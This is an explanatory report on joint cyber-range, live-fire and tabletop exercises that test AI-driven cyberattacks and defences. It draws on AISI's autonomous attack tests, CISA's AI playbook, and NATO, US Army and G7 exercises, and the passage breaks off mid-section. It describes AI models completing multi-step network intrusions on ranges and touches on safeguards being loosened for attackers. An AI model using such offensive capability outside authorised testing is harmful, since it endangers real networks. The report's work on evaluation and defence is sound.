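# Joint cyber-range simulations of AI-driven attacks with AI labs and high-risk organisations

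## What a cyber range is and how a joint simulation runs

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, sometimes with physical equipment attached, on which people can run attacks without harming real systems. Armed forces, universities and companies have long used ranges to train staff and test security products. AI labs and governments now also use them to learn how far an AI model gets when told to attack a network, and how defenders can respond.

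*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, carrying out each attack on its own.

A joint simulation is an exercise or test in which an AI lab or an evaluator takes part with at least one defending organisation or public authority. The defender is often a high-risk organisation, meaning one whose compromise would harm many people, such as a bank, a hospital, a government department or an AI lab itself. The participants usually rehearse a model-led campaign, which is a multi-step attack in which an AI model chooses and carries out most of the steps. Military exercises have also begun to include AI tools. NATO's cyber defence centre brought AI agents and an OpenAI product into its Crossed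 Swords exercise, as Kovacs reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026).

### The parts of a range

ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025), a buyers' guide from a European industry association, defines a cyber range as a representation of an organisation's computers and physical systems, its users and their activities, the attacks, and any outside service the organisation depends on.

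Most of the machines in a cyber range exist only as software. A large server runs a hypervisor, software that lets many simulated computers share the same hardware, and the builders use it to set up office PCs, file servers and firewalls much as an IT department would. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why his team built one. The hacking puzzles that evaluators had relied on until then usually consist of a few Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. A company network also has Windows machines, firewalls between its parts, and a great deal that is of no use to an attacker. Navigating it is tedious, and Ghanem thought models might well get stuck there.

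Operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and generators, is harder to imitate. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trains operators on scale models of a water treatment plant, a freight rail yard, a hydroelectric dam and a shipping port (PNNL, 2024). *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the FBI's 22,000-square-foot replica town in Huntsville, which has houses, a hospital and a data centre.

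If the attacker were the only one active on a network, defenders could spot the attack easily. Builders therefore add simulated staff who open documents and send messages, as well as a simulated internet. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, lists web pages, browsers and email among the services that a range can replicate. Not every range needs this. *Pandora* (2020), a paper on a range for autonomous attack tools, lists traffic and user behaviour among the elements of a range but leaves both out, because its experiments dealt only with tools that break into individual programs.

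The attacker also needs a way through the network. Builders can plant weaknesses, such as a reused password, or install old versions of real software with their flaws left in place. The great advantage of planting is that the builders know a complete path exists, so an attack can't have failed for lack of one. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, the sales page of a firm that built ranges for AISI, advertises this guarantee, which real networks don't offer. Ghanem also wanted false trails, and clues that link one part of the network to another, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of a different department. In his view, software that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses tends to lose that coherence.

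A range can also include security controls, which prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as network separation or monitoring. Organisers can measure an attacker without these controls, but including them also lets organisers see whether and when the attacker set off an alarm.

A hacking puzzle is scored only on whether the player finds a hidden string of text. On a range, organisers can measure an attack in more detail by counting its completed steps, checking whether data left the network, or seeing whether a simulated controller changed a physical process. They also score defenders. In the exercises of the Czech cyber agency NÚKIB, the defenders' score depends partly on whether legitimate services stay available. Without that rule, a team could defeat every attack by switching everything off.

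### Tabletop, live fire and automated test

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an attack and participants discuss and decide how to respond, but nobody carries out the attack. *What is a cyber exercise*, a course page from the Finnish university JAMK, quotes the standard definition, which excludes any use of equipment. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends the format for decision makers and managers. Its planning table allows two to eight hours for the session and four to eight weeks to prepare it, although the text beside the table gives a minimum of six months for discussion-based exercises. A tabletop can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but not whether the shutdown would work.

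In a live-fire exercise, the red team launches real attacks on systems in a range, the blue team defends them, and the white team organises, referees and scores the exercise. Many exercises add a green team, which keeps the range running and works out whether a server failed because of an attack or a fault. Zacharis and colleagues estimate that preparation takes 8 to 16 weeks for a competitive game on a range, and 16 to 32 weeks for a drill that may last only an hour or two. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a manual from the US research organisation MITRE, describes a hybrid in which the red team really does probe the network while the rest of the attack reaches the defenders as scripted events, or "injects".

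An automated test involves far fewer people. A program gives an AI model a starting point on the range, a goal and some tools, and the model works until it succeeds or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write in one attempt. The evaluators then reset the range and repeat the test, because the same model's progress can vary widely between attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* generally averaged ten attempts per model, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Such results are easy to repeat and compare, but the ranges in this study had no active defenders, defensive tooling or penalty for setting off an alert, so a noisy attacker could score as well as a quiet one.

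### Who takes part

The AI lab brings the model, sometimes an unreleased version, and wants to know how much harm the model could do and whether its safeguards (measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or block its answers) are good enough. An independent evaluator such as AISI brings a range and a scoring method that the lab did not design, and wants to know what models can do and how quickly that is changing. A national cyber agency brings knowledge of real attackers and a way to reach thousands of defenders, and wants to know what to advise them. The operator, such as a bank or a utility, brings its network plans, staff and playbook (a written plan of who does what, in which order, when someone detects an attack), and wants to know whether these would work in an attack. The regulator brings legal powers and a view across a whole sector, and wants to know whether essential services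 would keep running and which weaknesses many firms share.

One body can fill two of these roles, and few simulations include all five.

### One simulation from start to finish

Suppose a water utility, an AI lab, an evaluator and a national cyber agency agree to rehearse an attack together. They first choose a threat specific enough to build a range around, such as a criminal group that has an office worker's password, uses a freely downloadable model and wants to reach the pumps. The builders can then work out which machines they need, and the white team can define success. They also decide where the attack begins. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside, and Ghanem noted that his team had cut back its studies of phishing, a common way in, because it considered that risk already well evidenced.

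Next they build the network. The Pacific Northwest laboratory invents a company for each exercise, with an organisational chart, and connects real computers to one of its scale models. A third party, such as a team from Johns Hopkins University, writes the sequence of attacks. The utility in this example would contribute its real firewall rules and alarm settings, because testing another organisation's settings would teach it little.

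Before the simulation starts, the partners agree rules of engagement, which by Kick's definition authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without asking permission each time. The partners also need a "deconfliction" procedure, in which the red team and the organisers establish whether a suspicious event is part of the exercise or a real intrusion. They also need stop conditions: traffic leaving the range, a real emergency at the utility, or a risk to physical equipment. A human red team can read these rules and use its judgement, but when the attacker is a model, the organisers also have to build the limits into the range and give someone the means to cut the model off. Zacharis and colleagues place a go/no-go check between phases of an exercise, so that the partners can postpone if the range is not ready.

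The attack then begins. In one of the Pacific Northwest laboratory's exercises, the blue team logged on to find a ransom demand on its screens. The defenders investigate, report to the fictional company's officials and recommend a remedy, while the red team works towards one of several failure conditions that the organisers set beforehand. At the water plant, trainees could see the lights representing ultraviolet cleaning flicker and go out.

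The organisers keep records of both sides, which need a common clock. For the attackers, they store every command, every reply from the network and, if the attacker is a model, the text in which it worked out its next move. For the defenders, they store alerts, messages and the time of each decision. Ghanem pointed out that evaluators can use a model's logs to see how far it got, and defenders can use them to learn what its behaviour looks like on a network, which helps them detect it.

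The review has two parts. The first is a "hotwash", a debrief straight after the exercise, while people still remember what they were thinking. The second is the after-action review, which is slower and more analytical. At the laboratory, the trainees asked the red team how it had got in and evaded them. For the water utility, the merged records might show that the night shift saw the first alert within minutes and then spent three hours trying to reach the one director who could disconnect the pumps.

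So the utility changes its playbook to give the shift leader that authority. Zacharis and colleagues ask for an action plan at this point, and for somebody to monitor its progress. The partners then reset the range and run the attack again. If they repeat it exactly, they learn whether the change fixed that one problem. They also have to vary it, or the staff will only have learnt to handle an attack they have already seen.

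### The stages of an attack, and what a model changes

Most network attacks pass through similar stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, then gains a foothold by getting into one machine inside the network. From there the attacker looks around, takes over more powerful accounts, and moves from machine to machine until the goal is within reach. Finally, the attacker does the damage, such as stealing data, encrypting files, or stopping a pump. Thomas Edgar, who leads the Pacific Northwest exercises, said that the basic tactics differ little between sectors, although the computer at the end "might be controlling a railway switch or a water pump".

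Each stage consists of many smaller steps. One of AISI's ranges, a company network of about 20 machines in four separate segments, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Long chains of steps favour the defender, because blocking any one step is enough to break the chain. If an attacker had a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, the chance of completing all 32 would be 0.95³², or about 19%.

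A model can change this calculation, first because each attempt costs little. At the list prices AISI used, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models from late 2025 and early 2026, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices apply whether or not the attempt succeeded, and the cheapest model got less far than the others. In a separate project, AISI tested a copy of one of its own systems, and a model found a working multi-step attack for under £150 in tokens. Experienced engineers still had to spend time sorting the important findings from the noise.

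When attempts are cheap, an attacker can also run several at once. Ten independent attempts with a 19% chance each would give about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, because the same obstacle may stop all ten, and on a monitored network each failure gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. There is therefore good reason to distrust success rates from ranges where alerts have no consequences for the attacker.

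Speed matters in a different way. A defence works in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time the attacker needs to do damage.

Suppose the water utility needs half an hour to notice an attack, three hours to decide what to do and one hour to disconnect the pumps. This four-and-a-half-hour response is easily fast enough to stop an intruder who takes two days, but too slow to stop a model that takes two hours, even if every control works as designed and all staff follow the playbook.

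Models also adapt during an attack. If the blue team closes one route, a model may look for another, whereas a conventional attack script stops. An exercise with a fixed script can miss this behaviour. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that plan, act, check the outcome and revise the plan in a continuous loop. They expect this to speed up the search for targets, the break-in and the coordination between attackers.

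In an assessment of the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods. It did not expect the increase to come from new methods. If that is right, familiar controls remain useful, and defenders most need to rehearse the parts of their defence that depend on human reaction time.

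A test on an undefended range leaves most of this unanswered. AISI acknowledged that its results do not show how the same capabilities would fare against defended, real-world systems. An attack can fail because the attacker was weak or succeed because nobody was defending the system. Every design for a joint simulation therefore has to address two separate questions, whether the attacker can succeed and whether the defence holds, and it answers each only in part.

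## Tabletop exercises with AI companies, governments and operators

The organisers of a tabletop exercise decide in advance whether the attacker gets in, and leave open only how the participants respond. Since 2024 the US government, NATO and the G7 have all held discussion-based exercises or crisis games about cyberattacks, most of which included AI in the scenario. AI companies took part in the US exercises. The published accounts of the NATO and G7 exercises name no AI lab or evaluator, so these were not strictly joint simulations, but they involved public bodies that would have to act together during an attack campaign led by an AI model.

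### CISA's exercises of 2024 and the playbook

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir attended, as did several AI security firms, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a standing partnership with private companies, led the session.

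The 50 experts at the exercise worked through a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system, so AI was the target of the attack and not necessarily the means. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that CISA did not disclose the details at the time. Kyle Wilhoit of the security firm Palo Alto Networks said that participants also speculated about how attackers might use AI in future. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said one concrete result was that CISA worked out whom to contact in each company when an AI incident happens, and the companies learnt whom to contact in government. These contacts matter because a lab that notices a customer using a model to attack a hospital can't get a warning through quickly if nobody at the lab knows which agency to ring.

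Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted another exercise later that year. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a web page with scenario material from both events, the agency used this exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own operations. Across the two exercises, CISA also wanted to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and to find weak points in their response plans and the government's. CISA counted about 150 participating specialists across both events, so the Scale AI event was probably the larger one.

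CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It centres on a checklist of what a company should send the agency after discovering an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one. Much of the list would apply to any intrusion. The company describes what happened, how confident it is, and whether it knows this first-hand. It adds technical traces that others can use to look for the same attacker in their own networks, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, along with when the attacker used them. It also reports the victims, the wider damage, the repairs so far, and which security controls the attacker targeted or evaded.

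CISA also asks for details specific to AI, including the name, version, architecture and origin of the affected model, any software agents or outside platforms in use, and the external systems the model may have been able to reach. If someone manipulated the model with a crafted prompt, the agency asks for both the prompt and the model's response. CISA then checks and anonymises the material and combines it with information from other sources. It may notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, or help expose the attacker's infrastructure.

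The checklist fits a model-led campaign awkwardly because CISA wrote it with the AI system as the victim. A bank that suspected a model was running the attack against it would find no line for that and would have to record it under the attacker's tools or techniques. CISA also left "AI safety", which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, out of the playbook's scope and told companies to handle those risks under their own procedures. A water utility under attack would face a security incident and a danger to health at once, so it would need two plans.

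Everything in the playbook is voluntary. Companies' main incentive to share information is legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company shares information in the way the act requires, regulators may not use it against the company in enforcement, and the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. But the act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so a company that filled in the whole checklist might well send some details, perhaps about a model's architecture, without protection.

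Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook. The agency has since archived the press release containing that promise, with a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy or programmes. This doesn't prove that CISA has dropped the playbook, but the conditions for using it have worsened. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that the 2015 act briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown and that attempts at a long-term renewal have repeatedly stalled. A stopgap keeps the act's protections in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

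The agency is also weaker. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described it as still recovering from major workforce cuts, even as it promised deeper partnerships. A week later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussions of the government's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators. The most definite result of the June 2024 exercise was a set of contacts, which will go out of date as people leave.

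### The US Army and the technology firms

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior executives from technology and security companies to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks. The attacks were continuous and adaptive, and came faster than human defenders could respond. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, helped design and moderate the exercise.

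The Army asked the executives how AI agents could improve defence across its networks, and how to deal with weaknesses caused by old systems, uneven modernisation and incompatible networks. The group also looked at policies that might hinder wider AI use. According to Axios, in *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, much of the conversation was about newer models that find software flaws faster, and about using the same models to defend Army systems. Participants also discussed ways to lure and deceive an adversary's AI agents, and which defensive tasks the Army could hand over completely to machines. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, said that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

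Eubank came away with 19 points for reflection and improvement. The Army did not list them in its announcement but said that none was a specific product. It plans to test promising tools in pilots of 30 to 90 days, and officials told Axios they would begin to field and test "two potential units" of AI agents. An earlier exercise, held in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives, led to Project ARIA, a programme that covers AI models for troops in the field, budgeting and supply chains.

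OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell AI or security products, and the Army had asked them which existing capabilities would give its defenders an advantage. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the Army wanted to use what industry already had. That is a reasonable conversation for a buyer to have, but closer to market research than to a test of the Army's defences. Axios named twelve participating companies. Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model had caused much of the alarm that month, was not among them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It may still have taken part, because two other participants asked for anonymity.

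### NATO's exercise in Bydgoszcz

NATO held a three-day cyber exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which NATO and Ukraine staff and manage together. The Financial Times article *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* describes a scenario in which an authoritarian neighbour called Karti attacked the power grid of a fictional country, Perantsa, and caused a blackout. Two other scenarios involved a major flood and hackers who took over the banking system. Ukrainian officials played Karti and flooded social media with AI-generated messages that blamed each crisis on an incompetent and corrupt government and offered residents Karti's help. The Perantsa team replied with appeals for unity and warnings against looting. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians playing Russia came close to beating NATO in cyber war exercise* (2026) relayed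 this account on 7 June.

In the Bydgoszcz exercise, the AI wrote propaganda for a human team and did no hacking. The scenario assumed a blackout, and the players competed over what the population would believe about it, using a digital war-game platform from the French company Atos. Each side could respond to the other's moves, which made it more of a game than a plain tabletop exercise.

Judges, including academics and disinformation specialists, scored the contest, and Karti narrowly lost two of the scenarios. Later retellings made the result sound more technical than it was. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, credits the NATO teams with "successfully defending critical infrastructure systems in two of three scenarios". The Financial Times doesn't describe anyone defending a system, and a panel with that expertise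 was better placed to judge messages than technical defences. The Bydgoszcz contest is therefore not evidence that NATO can or can't keep an AI attacker out of a power grid.

The findings about coordination are more useful, though one of them may predate the exercise. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rötter, who directs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, said that government departments can "work beside each other but not with each other" and don't always align what they tell the public. FDD presents this as something she observed in the NATO teams, but in the Financial Times she describes it as a weakness Berlin already knew about and a reason why Germany paid for the exercise. FDD also reports that during the exercise itself, the teams had difficulty synchronising their responses across time zones because some participants joined remotely from their home countries. Teams in a real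 crisis would face the same difficulty, which an exercise with everyone in one room would have hidden.

Rötter also judged the Ukrainians more creative, better with AI and generally faster. She thought they may have lost because they did not keep to a few core messages. A Ukrainian participant disagreed and said that Russia changes its core messages every day. If that is right, the judges marked Karti down for imitating Russia accurately, as it was supposed to do.

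FDD wants NATO to run more exercises that combine attacks on infrastructure with AI-driven disinformation, and to invite Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. What happened in Bydgoszcz supports running more of these exercises, but FDD wants to invite the four countries because of a view of China that the exercise did not address.

### The G7's financial authorities

The G7 has held one relevant exercise in 2026 and announced others, and only the announced ones are explicitly about AI.

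On 18 May the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector, completed an exercise simulating a large-scale cyberattack on all G7 jurisdictions at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). They tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested. The group has also adopted a long-term strategy for more frequent and consistent exercises.

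The July announcement (Bank of Canada, 2026) mentions no AI in the scenario. It describes the exercise as a success but does not specify which improvements worked, how long the authorities took to reach one another, or what they would change, so outsiders can conclude only that the authorities practised. The participants may have learnt a good deal, and they have an obvious reason not to publish gaps in the defences of the world's payment systems. The group's previous exercise, in 2024, included 23 financial authorities and private industry, as the Banque de France reported. The 2026 announcement mentions no private firms, although banks and payment companies would be the first to see an attack.

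The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report, describes the aim as testing how well the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the drills concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

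InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026), a Ukrainian report, has the fullest account of the plan. Finance ministries and central banks would test whether they can spot a threat in time, share information and coordinate a response when an incident hits several countries at once. A representative of Japan's finance ministry said the results would feed into a review of security protocols and new instructions for responding to threats. Private banks might join, depending on the scenario. The G7 had published no dates, duration or scenarios by mid-October, and none of these reports mentions an AI lab. It would be strange to leave AI labs out of the exercises, because if a criminal group were attacking banks through a commercial model, the company that runs the model might be able to cut the group off, and the authorities would need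 to have practised asking it to.

### What people can learn at the table

Suppose a bank holds a tabletop exercise on an attack campaign led by an AI model. The facilitator announces that an alert at 2:10 on a Saturday morning shows an intruder moving towards the payment system. Under the bank's playbook, three people must approve disconnecting it: the head of security, the head of payments and the board member on call. They estimate that their approvals would take 20, 40 and 60 minutes in sequence, or two hours in total. If the attacker needs only 90 minutes from the alert to reach the payment system, the last approval would come 30 minutes too late.

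The bank has discovered this in a conference room, without a cyber range or an AI model. It can cut the two hours to 20 minutes by letting the head of security decide alone. The discussion may also reveal that a deputy thought the decision was hers, or that a contact number belongs to someone who left in the spring. Tabletops are good at finding such weaknesses in authority, contacts and approval. These weaknesses affect the time to decide, which is one part of the race between attacker and defender.

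Exercises give too favourable an estimate even of that term, because the people at the table are awake, have cleared their diaries and know that an attack is coming. Alexandru Fotescu, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, told the Financial Times that a game does not put players under the conditions Ukrainians might face, where "things are very emotional". An organiser can correct for some of this with little effort, for instance by ringing the board member without warning at two in the morning and timing the answer.

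A tabletop exercise cannot measure the other terms. The facilitator announced the alert, so the bank has not learnt whether its monitoring would have detected anything. It also does not know whether the payment system would disconnect cleanly, or whether the attacker would already have found another way in. The facilitator has to invent how the attacker reacts once the bank closes the first route.

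Somebody had to choose the 90-minute figure, and a tabletop discussion can't show how long a real attacker would need. If an attacker would need six hours, the old approval chain was adequate, and the bank has needlessly given one person the power to halt payments. If 15 minutes would be enough, the new rule is also too slow.

### The case for tabletops, and who writes the outcome

The best argument for tabletop exercises is that they require little time and preparation. CISA needed four hours of participants' time and the Army half a day, and ENISA's planning figures allow far less preparation for a tabletop than for a technical drill. Tabletops also attract senior people who can change a budget or a chain of command, such as the executives and generals who met at the Pentagon, who would have had little to do on a cyber range. A tabletop can cover a failure across seven countries' financial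 systems, which nobody could build on a range, or an attack that no current model could carry out. It also requires no access to an unreleased model, so organisers don't have to negotiate for it.

Critics can object that the organisers determine the outcome of these exercises. The Army's scenario, for example, specified attacks faster than human defenders could respond. Afterwards Eubank said that if AI merely augments the human, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". He may be right, but the exercise isn't evidence for his claim, because its designers had already assumed that humans would be too slow. Companies that sell automated defence then took part in discussing the remedy. The players in Bydgoszcz had more freedom, but the result still depended on the judges' views of what makes good propaganda.

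This objection weakens some findings more than others. Problems such as a missing telephone number, or two ministries that both believe they are in charge, exist whatever the scenario, so the findings about CISA's contacts and the time-zone trouble in Bydgoszcz still hold. Findings about who won, how much time the defenders had or which technology they need depend on the organisers' assumptions, and readers can't judge those findings without seeing the assumptions. CISA eventually published scenario material. The Army has described its scenario only in outline, and the G7 group has revealed little beyond the scale of its imagined attack.

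Organisers could weaken the objection by basing the attacker's speed and success rate on measurements. AISI's tests provide such figures, although for undefended networks. A facilitator could use the measured success rates to decide the outcome of each stage at random, so that neither the players nor the organisers knew beforehand whether the attack would succeed. The bank in the example could also run the discussion three times, with the clock set to 15 minutes, 90 minutes and six hours, and see which of its decisions work in all three.

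## Live exercises between human teams that use AI

In a live-fire exercise the red team has to break in, so no facilitator decides whether the attack succeeds or how long it takes. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, held two large live exercises in 2026. Locked Shields, in April, trained defenders, and Crossed Swords, in November, trained attackers as well. People used AI in both, but as publicly described, neither was set up to measure how much the AI contributed.

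### How organisers score the teams

Blue teams earn points for keeping services running while the red team attacks them. Typically, a program tries to use each service every few minutes, as a customer or clerk would, and the team loses points when the service doesn't respond. Spain's Defence Staff (2026) reported that its team came first in this category, "usability", at Locked Shields 2026, while its strategic communications team came eighth.

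The white team can score detection by comparing the defenders' incident reports with the red team's log, which gives the time and target of each attack. It can score recovery by timing how long a compromised system takes to return to a clean state. People have to mark the other tasks, such as the situation reports, threat intelligence, dealings with the media and forensic puzzles that Mauno Pihelgas, a regular participant, mentions.

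The organisers then add up the points, and the total can obscure what an AI tool did. The invented points below are for a team that does the same exercise twice, once without AI and once with it.

| Category | Maximum | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services available | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Attacks stopped | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Reporting | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Recovery | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

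With AI, the team stops a third more attacks. It also cuts off more legitimate users because the tool blocks too much, and the team's reports get worse because nobody checks the drafts. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the AI made no difference. Both the tool's developer and a hospital that can't tolerate an outage would want to know about the four points lost on availability.

### Locked Shields 2026

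According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in Locked Shields 2026, most of them working from their home countries. They formed 16 teams, each playing a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally. Over two days the teams defended power grids, 5G networks, and satellite and battle management systems against about 8,000 attacks. The organisers added an election system in 2026. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that a joint team from Latvia and Singapore won.

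The power grid was the most elaborate part of the range. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, built the power generation side from 99 virtual machines and 69 pieces of physical control equipment, including the controllers and operator screens found in real plants. It connected this to a transmission system that CCDCOE had already built. If the red team disrupted transmission, every blue team was affected, and if one team's generator failed, the shortage spread to its neighbours. The builders restored every component to a verified state overnight.

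Tim Conway, who leads SANS's industrial control courses, said the main lesson was how to keep infrastructure running through a successful attack. SANS describes the defenders as almost all military, with no power engineers among them. In *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026), however, a CCDCOE representative said participants generally come from the military, government and the private sector. The Latvian telecoms group LMT, for example, supplied seven of the winning team's defenders. But few of the defenders run infrastructure for a living, so a utility can't use the results to predict how its own control room would cope.

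The best account of how defenders used AI comes from the Partners' Run, the final rehearsal, held in March, where 16 teams from universities, companies and defence organisations faced about 6,000 attacks. Pihelgas has taken part in Locked Shields with a joint AI research team from CCDCOE, the Swiss defence agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy. The team has explored whether agents can sort large numbers of alerts, add information about the affected system and the likely attacker, and rank incidents by the threat to service availability. The aim is for agents to handle the repetitive parts of an investigation while people make the decisions.

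In one of the team's experiments, several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each machine found it independently, at slightly different times. If the agents had shared information, the first discovery could have warned the rest. Pihelgas therefore expects defenders to use several specialised agents that exchange information, such as one that reads logs and another that advises on repairs. He also found that blocking an attacker's internet address helps less than it used to, because attackers rent cloud servers and can replace them within minutes. These are an experienced defender's observations, published on the user forum of Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, and he gives no figures for time saved or attacks caught.

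*Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026), by the security firm Alias Robotics, claims a successful demonstration of the firm's own language models at Locked Shields 2026. This is weaker evidence because the firm is assessing its own product. The exercise's fictional background also included AI-generated election scenarios.

The CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan that the most novel lesson concerned language models, which now work with few restrictions and are a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence. The representative said nothing comparable had existed even a year earlier. The organisers watched both sides, so their impression deserves some weight. But it doesn't show which side gained more, and that matters most to a defender. If AI makes the red and blue teams both twice as fast, the outcome is the same as before. The number of attacks doesn't show which side gained more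 either, because the organisers largely decide how many to launch.

### Crossed Swords 2026

Crossed Swords ran from 2 to 6 November 2026 in Tallinn. *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. The exercise combines cyber and conventional military operations, and Kovacs describes the 2026 edition as training in offensive cyber operations. OpenAI’s support made it a joint simulation in the full sense.

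OpenAI provided access to its models through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with the company's help. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), participants also evaluated the agents, and the exercise emphasised human oversight. The published accounts describe the agents' work only as "cyber operations".

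Nobody appears to have published what tasks the agents had, how often they succeeded, what mistakes they made, or how they compared with people doing the same work. It would be especially useful to know how often a person had to approve an agent's action, how long that took and how often the person refused, because an exercise can emphasise human oversight even if people approve every action.

Some figures reported alongside the news concern other work. The 300 billion tokens a month are the peak usage of NATO's core institutions. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also reported that in a review by two EU bodies, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed. That review used several companies' models to examine source code, without a live opponent.

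OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* presents Daybreak as a way for trusted defenders to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes, but Crossed Swords trains people to attack. These purposes are compatible if the participants attacked only a cyber range and had permission to do so. It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI loosened any safeguards for them.

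The 2025 edition had a clearer experimental design. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides by the exercise's two directors, describes participants planning an operation first without AI and then with it. They used freely available models on a small server of their own, which could search the exercise documents and NATO's planning doctrine. Dall and Hladky write that results that would have taken hours to compile arrived in seconds but needed an expert to check them and spot the gaps.

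The slides contain no scores. The planners had already worked through the scenario once before the round with AI, so they would probably have been faster and better in that round even without a model. If half the planners had started with AI, the directors could have separated the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

### An AI planner and 17 blue teams

The most detailed published comparison of AI with Locked Shields teams is *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, which covers the planning before the attacks start. At that stage, each team's leader has to decide which systems to protect first and how many people to put where. Sarjakivi and Moilanen, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, had AI agents write plans for the 2025 exercise, in which 17 blue teams received the same scenario, rules and orders.

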